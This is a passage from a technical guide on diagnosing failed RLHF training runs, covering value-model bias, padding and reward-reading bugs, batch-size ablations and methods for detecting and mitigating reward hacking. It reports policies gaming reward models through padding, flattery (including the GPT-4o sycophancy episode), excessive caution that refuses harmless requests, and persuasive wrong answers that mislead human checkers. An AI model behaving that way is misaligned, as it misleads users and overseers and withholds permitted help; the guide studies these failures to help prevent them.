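$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value model's prediction, $r$ the reward at each token, $T$ the length of the response, and $\lambda$ a setting, usually 0.95, that gives later prediction errors less weight. Suppose the predictions rise evenly from −5 to 0 over 50 tokens, and the response then scores 0, which is the average. Every advantage should be zero, but the first token gets 1.85, the tenth-from-last token gets 0.80, and the last gets 0.10. Training then favours early tokens over late ones, and the responses get shorter.

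Yuan and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to write long chains of reasoning for competition mathematics. From the start, its responses got shorter and its accuracy fell, even though the reward came from an automatic check of the answer, which is unlikely to favour any particular length.

They fixed it by training the value model before the policy. The supervised model writes responses, the value model learns to predict their final rewards, and this continues until its predictions stop improving. The team can then save the value model and reuse it in later runs. A convenient measure is the explained variance:

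$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual return} - \text{predicted return})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{actual return})}$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant.

The second change was to set λ to 1 for the value model's targets while keeping it at 0.95 for the policy. At 0.95, only 8% of the final reward directly reaches a token 50 places earlier, and almost none reaches one 500 places earlier. The value model can still learn about the reward through its predictions at later tokens, but this takes many updates, a delay that setting λ to 1 avoids. Together, the two changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. TRL uses the same λ for the value model and the policy, 0.95 by default.

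Other teams working on reasoning and multi-step tasks have reported similar results. *VAPO* (2025) adopts the same value pretraining. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialised value model made the policy collapse immediately, and a warm-up prevented the collapse. Initialising the value model to predict a constant 0.1 worked about as well, and learning was faster because the policy could start training straight away. The paper still recommends a warm-up as a safeguard. *S3AC* (2026) compared two sets of warm-up data for a 35B model. The set with responses from several policies led to faster learning and a better final result for the same number of policy updates, although the two sets also differed in size.

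It's less clear how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues started their value models from the reward models and got good results, but their summaries were at most 53 tokens long. The bias can build up more over a 1,000-token answer. You can check for it by plotting the average advantage against token position in the first batch. The line should be roughly flat. If it slopes downwards, you can warm up the value model or switch to RLOO, which has no value model.

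A limit on the value model's updates can also delay it. TRL's PPO trainer stops pushing a prediction once it has moved 0.2 from its value at the start of the batch, so a prediction that has to rise from −5 to 0 needs about 25 batches. This hardly matters in a run of 1,953 batches, but it takes up a quarter of a 100-batch run. If the reward model's scores were five times as large, the rise would take about 125 batches.

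### Clipping, noise and ties

Later passes over a batch can add little because PPO drops tokens that have reached its clipping limit. RLHF Book gives illustrative figures of 5% to 30% for a healthy clip fraction and more than half for a policy that is changing too fast. When the clip fraction is very high, adding passes mostly uses more GPU time, and a lower learning rate or more new batches would be better. If the fraction is zero despite four passes per batch, the steps are probably too small.

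Noise in the advantages also slows learning, because steps in random directions partly cancel. With $k$ responses per prompt, the noise in RLOO's leave-one-out average multiplies the variance of the advantage by $k/(k-1)$. The factor is 2 for two responses, 1.33 for four and 1.07 for sixteen. Going from two to four therefore removes a third of the variance, but going beyond eight removes little more. At that point, adding prompts to the batch is a better use of the same computing time.

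In RLOO and GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing if all its responses get the same reward. Ties are rare with a reward model that outputs a continuous score, but common with pass-or-fail rewards. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time on each prompt, four samples all get the same reward on 66% of prompts. Only about 44 prompts in a batch of 128 are then useful, so the policy gets much less training than the batch size suggests. A few lines of code can count the prompts whose responses all got the same reward.

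### Faults that look like slow learning

Four of the implementation details that Huang and colleagues documented can make a run look too short when more steps would not fix it.

The first is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If it stays on, the same response gets a different probability each time the code computes it. This makes the KL divergence unreliable, and PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed. A random increase of 0.2 in a token's log probability makes the ratio 1.22, which is past the usual clipping limit of 1.2. One can check for this by computing the log probabilities of one batch twice without an update in between, which should give the same values.

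Another common fault is padding that keeps the supervised model from learning when to stop. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code pads the shorter ones, and many setups use the end-of-sequence token as padding. The supervised loss leaves out padding tokens, so in these setups it also leaves out the real end tokens. The policy starts from this model and may use its early updates to learn to end its answers. A separate padding token prevents this. The quickest check is to count how many of the supervised model's responses end before the length limit.

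The code may also read the reward at the wrong token. The reward model is trained only on its score at the end token, and its output elsewhere is meaningless. For one response from a 1B policy, the output was 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Huang and colleagues' code finds the end token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one. If the end token and padding token are the same, this method lands one token too early. The search must also skip the prompt, because short prompts have padding on their left. A team can catch either mistake by scoring 20 responses with both the reward model's evaluation code and the RL code, which should give almost identical scores. Moving the padding from right to left changed the average score of a 6.9B reward model by only 0.0005.

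Unfinished responses have no end token, so they have no valid score. Huang and colleagues believe that OpenAI's original code gave them a fixed score of −1. This discourages unfinished responses only if finished ones usually score above −1. Two of the supervised model's summaries in their paper scored −3.4 and −4.0, and a policy at that level could raise its reward by never finishing. TRL avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward model's score for an unfinished response. With either method, finished responses should have a clearly higher average score than unfinished ones.

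### Published ablations

The most detailed comparison of PPO settings is by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Starting from a batch size of 64, they normalised the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each batch, then raised the batch size (their default was 512), then let the reference model slowly follow the policy. They trained a 7B model on dialogue, scoring it with a separate reward model, and a 34B model on two sets of programming problems. In the table, pass@5 and pass@1k are the shares of problems solved by at least one of 5 or 1,000 attempts.

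| Model | Dialogue reward | APPS, easiest problems (pass@5) | APPS, hardest problems (pass@5) | CodeContest (pass@1k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

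On programming, basic PPO did much worse than the supervised model on all three measures shown. Normalising the advantages closed most of the gap, and the larger batch added a substantial gain. On dialogue, the only task here with a learned reward model, the larger batch didn't change the score. A small batch is therefore a plausible cause of failure, but these results don't make it a likely one for ordinary RLHF. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the table also doesn't show what a larger batch would do without normalisation.

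TRL's default is 8 responses per GPU, or a batch of 64 on eight GPUs. RLHF Book recommends 256 to 1,024 prompts and calls larger batches one of the easiest ways to stabilise training. It also warns that changing the learning rate can't fully compensate for a different batch size in PPO, because clipping ties the effective step size to the batch size.

Normalising the rewards is different from normalising the advantages. When Huang and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won less often. At matched lengths, they did about as well as policies trained without this normalisation.

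Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of learning rates in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They trained a 2B model with 17 algorithms, trying learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ and three KL coefficients for each. The best rate was usually 10⁻⁷, the lowest they tried. At that rate, GRPO's policies beat the supervised model 75% of the time on summaries and 68% on dialogue, so 10⁻⁷ is not too low in itself. PPO did best at 10⁻⁶ on summaries and 10⁻⁷ on dialogue, with win rates of 58% and 59%. With 200 prompts per comparison, those win rates exceed 50% by only slightly more than the 6.9-point margin of error.

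Spangher and colleagues suggest limiting either the size of the updates or the distance from the supervised model, since doing both may restrict the policy too much. A team that has already lowered its learning rate may not need a large KL coefficient as well.

| Recipe | Learning rate | Batch size | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling to zero | 512 | 7,812 optimiser steps |
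| Xu and colleagues, 2024, dialogue | 10⁻⁵ | 512, in four minibatches | 5 epochs |
| RLHF Book, 2026 | 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 to 1,024 prompts | 2 to 6 passes per batch |
| Hugging Face, current 1B example | 3 × 10⁻⁶, falling to zero | 64 per GPU | 1,000,000 episodes |

Run lengths in other recent work vary just as widely. Brown and colleagues (2025) used less than a tenth as many responses as the Hugging Face example, and one policy trained by Raychev and colleagues (2026) was well past its peak performance by step 460. No step count is right for every task, so these recipes are most useful for spotting a setting that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

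### When more training makes the policy worse

More training steps help only while the policy's judged quality is still rising. Without a KL penalty, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its KL divergence. Under the RL formula of Gao and colleagues, this would raise the gain from 60% to 85% of the maximum for a run that had stopped at a sixteenth of the KL divergence where the gain peaks. For a run that had stopped at the peak, it would lower the gain to 61% of the maximum. Raising the learning rate also tends to increase the KL divergence, so it too can push the policy past the peak.

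The two 1B runs by Huang and colleagues that collapsed had the same settings and length as the successful ones. They ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, and one policy had started writing summaries as long strings of words without spaces. More steps would have further reinforced the behavior that the reward model was overrating.

Before extending a run, the team should compare its last checkpoint directly with one from around the halfway point, using the judge from the main evaluation. If the later checkpoint wins, more training is reasonable. If it loses, the team should go back to the earlier one. The reward model's score is not a reliable basis for this choice. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward on their dialogue tasks, but that rule would have ranked the two collapsed runs above the successful ones.

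## When the policy games the reward model

Reward hacking is the hardest cause to spot because the training logs look normal. The reward model's score rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so only an outside judge can show that the responses haven't improved and may even be worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. At 1.5B parameters, the supervised model won 37.8% of its comparisons with the reference answers, while the policy won 26.9% after ordinary RL.

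The KL divergence can't reveal that a policy is gaming the reward model, because it measures how much the policy has changed, not whether it has improved. Suppose the supervised model opens 20% of its answers by complimenting the user. A policy that always does this, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence from the supervised model of only ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats. If the supervised model had done it 5% of the time, the divergence would be 3 nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the policy to pick up several bad habits like this.

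### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model's score is partly quality and partly error, and the policy gains equally from both. If the errors are random and the reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, the Gaussian model used earlier implies that only about 35% of any rise in score is an improvement in quality. The rest comes from choosing responses that the reward model overrates.

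Real errors are less random than this, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for answering the question and 0.6 for padding, while readers would give 1 point for the answer and subtract 0.5 for padding.

| Response | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question, brief | 1 | 1 |
| Answers the question, padded | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Misses the question, brief | 0 | 0 |
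| Misses the question, padded | −0.5 | 0.6 |

If the supervised model writes all four answers equally often, the average quality is 0.25, and the reward model ranks four of the six possible pairs correctly. Training first teaches the policy to answer the question, because that raises the score most, and average quality rises to 0.75. The remaining pairs each compare a brief answer with a padded one, and the reward model wrongly scores the padded one higher every time. Further training therefore makes every answer padded, and quality drops to 0.5. The reward model's average score rises throughout, from 0.8 to 1.3 to 1.6.

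So the reward model's accuracy falls even though nobody has changed the reward model. The policy has stopped making the mistakes it could catch.

Ono and colleagues measured this decline with a 1B Pythia policy that summarised Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model as the gold reward. As the KL divergence grew, the training reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries dropped towards 50%. The share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign also grew during training. A wrong sign means that the update made a below-average response more likely or an above-average one less likely.

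### Longer answers

Producing longer responses is the best-documented form of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human preference labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine which answer counts as better. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad responses.

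| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the score gain that remains at matched length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
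| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The bottom two rows suggest how the problem starts. The labels favour longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that most training pairs had little effect on the reward model in either direction, and that in most of the pairs the model learned easily, the longer response was the preferred one.

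The length-only reward is 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when a response has the target number of tokens. Policies trained on it matched those trained on learned reward models on all three datasets. This doesn't show that the judge considered only length, because longer responses sometimes won less often. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while picking the longest of eight supervised responses gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only policy wrote longer responses and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetition, leaving more descriptive writing as the easiest way to reach the target.

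The 2% figure for WebGPT is also unreliable, because few supervised answers were as long as the policy's. With a KL coefficient three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%.

These results come from 2023 7B models trained with small adapters (LoRA) instead of full fine-tuning. Length does not necessarily explain the whole gain, since the PPO summaries in Huang and colleagues (2024) also won at matched lengths. Reward models trained on labels from language models can still learn to reward length, since some recent judges score longer answers higher.

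### Formatting, stock phrases and caution

The evidence on formatting is less direct. Most of Soumik's judges preferred markdown, and a reward model trained on labels from such judges will probably give markdown higher scores too. A stock phrase, such as the opening line shared by the stories by Raychev and colleagues, counts as hacking only if it raises the score without improving the response.

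A policy can also become too cautious. It may refuse harmless requests, qualify every claim, or recommend a professional when the user asked for a simple fact. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, list excessive caution among the common signs of reward hacking, along with off-target answers and repetitive text. They trained reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and found more hacking on the harmlessness prompts.

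A policy may learn to refuse harmless requests, probably because refusals often win in harmlessness data, where the alternative is a dangerous answer. The reward model may then score a refusal highly even when the request is innocent. The overall win rate can miss this if most test prompts don't involve sensitive subjects, so it helps to keep a separate set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen process, and count the refusals at each checkpoint.

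### Flattery

The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

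Adding a reward signal can reward a habit that the main reward model penalizes. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a plain one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 1 higher. If the second signal has a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, flattery raises it by 0.1. Training then makes flattery more common instead of rarer, even though only the weight has changed. A team that adds a reward signal should therefore test the combined score on pairs of answers that differ only in the bad habit.

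Testing before release also didn't stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the offline tests missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in live comparisons liked it and OpenAI released the update. Those users' preferences were a partly independent check, but they had the same weakness as the ratings used in the reward. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation without its reward models, so the case is better evidence that flattery can get through testing than of which change caused it.

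### Answers that persuade without being right

A judge may miss reward hacking if the policy has learned to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a Llama-2-7B policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B coding model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

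The team hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. The checkers saw outputs for 250 questions per dataset without knowing which model wrote them. For story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on human ratings of arguments for this task.

| | Stories, general reward model | Stories, task-specific reward model | Programs |
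|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that people judged correct | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before → after RL | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after RL | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate than before. The policies had learned to invent convincing statistics, argue consistently for the wrong answer and write tangled programs that passed the few tests a checker would think of. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set. The supervised model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the checker's first test.

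Later work casts serious doubt on how far these numbers apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the story at all. Neither the policy nor the reward model could tell which answers were right, so there was little except persuasive argument to reward.

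Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the signs of hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made some difference.

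They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two versions. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, which may have affected those results by an unknown amount. Wen's team told them it had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real checkers can't read everything either. The experiment is still good evidence of what a policy learns when its reward model can't check the facts.

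A team can check its own pipeline for the same fault in an hour. It can print the exact text that the policy and the reward model each receive for 20 long prompts, then ask someone to judge the responses using only the reward model's text. If that person can't tell which answer is right, the reward model can't score the responses reliably either.

### Four checks during training

Every few hundred steps, you can repeat the accuracy test from before training to see whether the reward model has become less accurate on the policy's responses. At each checkpoint, the current policy generates two new responses to each of the same 400 held-out prompts, and an outside judge compares them. With 400 pairs, the test will reliably detect a fall of about 10 points, for example from 62% to 52%. Five checkpoints need 4,000 judgements if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

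Accuracy can also fall because the policy's responses have become too similar to rank reliably. In that case, the judge will call more pairs a tie. If the judge still has clear preferences and the reward model disagrees with them, hacking is the more likely cause.

**A second reward model can help detect gaming** if it starts from a different pretrained model and learns from different comparisons. Dividing each model's rise in score by the standard deviation of its scores for the supervised model's responses puts the two on the same scale. Suppose the training reward model's score is up 2 standard deviations halfway through the run and 3 at the end, while the second model's is up 1.2 halfway through and only 0.9 at the end. The policy probably spent the second half of the run exploiting the training reward model's errors. If both scores keep rising, the reason may simply be that both models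 favor long answers, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

**Comparing scores at matched length** shows how much of the policy's gain came from writing longer responses. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide, calculated the rise in score within each group, and averaged the rises, weighted by the number of responses in each group. For example, suppose the supervised model writes 80% short responses that score 0 and 20% long ones that score 1, while the policy writes 20% short ones that score 0.1 and 80% long ones that score 1.1. The average score has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but by only 0.1 within each group, so 86% of the gain came from length. This comparison needs enough responses of similar length from both models. It can also be made with the judge's verdicts, as length-controlled win rates do.

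Reading the 30 responses whose scores most exceed those of the supervised model's answers to the same prompts will show what the reward model favors more clearly than reading a random sample. Editing the responses can test any feature that keeps recurring. If the policy often opens with a compliment, the test is to delete the compliment from 100 responses and score them again. If the average score drops by 0.5 and readers don't miss the compliment, it was raising the score without improving the responses. The same test works for headings, disclaimers and closing summaries.

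### Detectors inside the reward model

The checks above need a judge or a reader. Miao and colleagues propose a cheaper signal from inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short list of numbers and then computes the score from that list. Training rewards it for predicting people's choices and penalises it for keeping any other information about the response:

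$$\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; c\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual preference objective. The second penalizes information about the response in $s$, the compressed representation, which includes some random noise. The strength of the penalty is set by $c$. A representation that contains no information about the response matches the standard Gaussian and has zero penalty. Each detail the model keeps increases the penalty, so training discourages it from keeping details that don't help predict preferences.

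In this compressed space, hacked responses tend to lie far from the supervised model's. The detector measures that distance with

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's representations. This resembles ordinary squared distance, but it counts a deviation as larger in directions where the supervised responses hardly vary. The detector flags a response if its distance would occur less than 1% of the time among supervised responses. With a two-number representation, the cutoff for $D^2$ is 9.2, and it rises with more numbers. If 60 of 500 responses exceed the cutoff when about 5 should, the policy is writing something quite unlike what the supervised model wrote.

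Miao and colleagues tested this on four models of 7B or 8B parameters and 15 datasets. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in the runs where quality declined. A team could stop training when it sees such a rise.

The detector was tested against labels from GPT-4, which identified hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, so both the labels and the test could have missed a new kind of hacking. A team also has to train InfoRM before it can use the detector, because the distances were much less informative in an ordinary reward model, where many outliers were normal responses. And since a large distance means only that a response is unusual, the detector might also flag a policy that discovered a much better way of answering.

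Probing the policy itself has worked less well so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its program is wrong. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance, but theirs did barely better than chance on the wrong programs from the RLHF policy.

### InfoRM as a remedy

InfoRM can also replace the ordinary reward model in training. The table shows how often policies trained with InfoRM beat policies trained in other ways, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win. The InfoRM policies in the table were trained without a KL penalty.

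| Opponent | Llama2-7B, helpfulness | Llama2-7B, harmlessness | Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no KL penalty | 72% | 78% | 79% | 82% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 77% | 53% | 74% | 46% |
| Ensemble, average score | 67% | 71% | 56% | 65% |
| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 67% | 70% | 63% | 68% |

The gains over an unpenalised run are large, but few teams would train that way with a learned reward model, so a run with a KL penalty is a fairer comparison. Against that run, InfoRM won easily on helpfulness prompts and was about even on harmlessness prompts, where its policies still declined late in training. Penalising the distance $D$ in the RL reward reduced that decline. With this penalty, the policy won between 58% and 61% of harmlessness comparisons against plain InfoRM, but only 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

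On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM seems to have improved the quality the policy reached, because it beat runs in which a KL penalty had already prevented the fall in quality. It requires no new labels, but the team has to retrain the reward model and choose the weight $c$. On RewardBench, it was only 1 to 4 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model.

### Ensembles and bounded scores

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree. If three models score one response 2, 2 and 2 and another 5, 1 and 0, both average 2, but taking the lowest score gives the first a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 0. A softer version takes the average and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

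Ono and colleagues tested the softer version with an ensemble of three reward models, each smaller than the single model used by the other methods so that the total size was similar. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble prevented most of the damage, but the policies only performed about as well as the supervised models. On summaries, it did worse than ordinary RL at all four model sizes. With Pythia 1B, the policy trained with the ensemble won only 6.1% of its comparisons with human summaries, compared with 15.7% for the supervised model. Larger ensemble members did not help.

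Ensembles can't catch an error that all their members share. If every member was trained on data that favours long answers, they will all give a padded answer a very high score. Scoring with several full-sized models also takes several times the memory. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one avoids the extra memory, but InfoRM's policies beat this method too, by 72% or more on the Llama2 and Qwen models.

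A team can also limit how much a single high score adds to the reward. It can subtract the score of a supervised response to the same prompt from the score of the policy's response, then pass the difference through the logistic function. The result is the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. A lead of 2 points then gives a reward of 0.88, a lead of 4 gives 0.98 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so the policy gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

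In the earlier example of a nonsense string that scores 1,000, writing the string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by at most 0.005 instead of 9.9. Bounding adds little computation because the supervised responses need scoring only once. But it keeps the scores in the same order, so padding still raises the reward if the reward model prefers it, though by less at high scores. Bounding is therefore more likely to delay the fall in quality than to raise its peak. It also shrinks the spread of scores, so the team has to choose β again.

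### Removing a known bias

If the team knows which feature the policy is exploiting, it can correct for that feature directly. Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length and had simulated judges compare the results with ordinary PPO. The supervised model won 42%, 42% and 37% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO.

| Correction | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient three times as large | 45% | 45% | 43% |
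| Scores rescaled by their running mean and spread | 49% | 46% | 41% |
| Equal numbers of long and short winners in the preference data | Training failed | 57% | 44% |
| Extra pairs with answers to the wrong question | 49% | 58% | 44% |

Tripling the KL coefficient eliminated most of the gain over the supervised model. Balancing the data worked very well on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model. But balancing discards comparisons, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from.

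The method in the last row adds pairs in which a poor answer to the question is preferred to a good answer to a different one. These pairs require no labelling, and they weakened the link between score and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the resulting policy did about as well as ordinary PPO but used 139 tokens per answer, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO. No correction beat ordinary PPO on every dataset, but the judges may favour long answers, which would make the shorter policies look worse than they are.

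### Discounting the updates most likely to be wrong

Ono and colleagues' own method, published in April 2026, keeps the existing reward model and changes how much the policy learns from each response. It asks how far the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage switched sign. Most reward models compute the score by multiplying a list of internal features, $h$, by a list of weights. If only those final weights can change, the smallest change that flips the sign of response $j$'s advantage $A_j$ is

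$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group of responses to the same prompt. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how much error to allow for.

Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group's average. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. The reward model scored both responses equally, but the policy learns to avoid the second because its features are further from the average, which makes its high score easier to overturn.

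In practice, the code sets $\varepsilon$ from each batch so that a chosen share of the responses, for example 40%, falls below it. The table shows win rates against reference answers, as judged by the gold reward model, for the method, the supervised model, ordinary RL (a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation) and other remedies. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained. AdvPO estimates the reward model's uncertainty from its training data and lowers the reward accordingly.

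| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary RL | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
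| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Advantage-sign method | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The new method helped most where ordinary RL did worst. On AlpacaFarm at 1.5B, ordinary RL scored 11 points below the supervised model, while the new method scored 11 points above it. At 3B, the new method beat the supervised model by 2.9 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 3.4, so that gain may not be real. The method made almost no difference to the Qwen summaries, where ordinary RL already worked well.

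For Pythia 1B summaries, there is good evidence that the new method raised the peak gold reward. With ordinary RL, gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then declined. Even that peak was below the new method's final reward, so ordinary RL with perfect early stopping would not have matched it. The new method still needs a KL penalty, because both runs collapsed with β at 0.001.

A training step took 7.5 seconds with or without the method, compared with 10.9 seconds for AdvPO. To use it, the team needs only the reward model's final features and weights. The benefit was largest with 116,000 comparisons, the smallest dataset tested, and shrank as the data grew.

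The comparison somewhat favours all the remedies, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the gold reward model's evaluations, which an ordinary team doesn't have. Several results for the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO also come from a single run. The method also can't detect errors that the reward model makes with high confidence. If padding raises the score by a wide margin without changing the other features much, $\Delta$ is large and the policy keeps learning to pad.

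### New evidence about the policy's own responses

Adversarial reward auditing, proposed in February 2026, trains two extra models. One searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and the other learns to recognise them. RL then gives less reward to responses that the second model flags. This could raise the peak by removing errors in the reward, but only the kinds that the first model finds.

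Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses addresses the cause more directly. In the padding example, a few hundred comparisons between brief and padded answers would be enough to show that readers prefer the brief ones. The original data may contain very few such pairs, because most of the supervised model's responses differed in more obvious ways.

At two minutes per pair, labelling 2,000 comparisons takes about 67 hours. The team can add the pairs already judged for the accuracy checks to the new training set, but it then needs different prompts for later checks. It should also keep the old comparisons in the set, or the reward model may lose the ability to detect mistakes the policy has stopped making.

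Training can restart from the checkpoint with the best win rate instead of the last one, so that it doesn't have to undo behavior the policy learned in between. The team also has to choose β again for the new reward model.

In theory, new comparisons should both raise the peak and delay the fall, though Gao and colleagues did not test this. If the comparisons help, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses should recover first. If accuracy recovers but the win rate still doesn't improve after further training, hacking was probably not the only problem.

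## Which setting to change first, with worked cases

After finding a likely cause, a team should begin with the actions that cost least and reveal most. For most failed runs, this order works:

1. Judge the checkpoints that the run has already saved.
2. Check the reward scale and the code, and run the best-of-n test.
3. Change one training setting and train again.
4. Retrain the reward model.

The first two steps need no training. Judging five checkpoints on 500 prompts in both orders takes 5,000 judgements. A best-of-16 test on 500 prompts takes 8,500 responses, less than 1% of the million Hugging Face used for its 1B summarisation run. If the best-of-n test fails, the team should skip step 3.

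The first setting to change is the checkpoint, because one of those already saved may be good. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a training reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and an evaluation that ranked models differently when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Verma worked with automatic checks and only a few GPUs, but it is just as easy in RLHF to trust a rising reward or a small evaluation.

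Checking the code comes before changing the settings because tuning can't make up for a bug. On programming problems, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO setup did worse than the supervised model until they normalised the advantages. Trying new values of β instead could have wasted weeks.

### The first change for each finding

| Finding | First change | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
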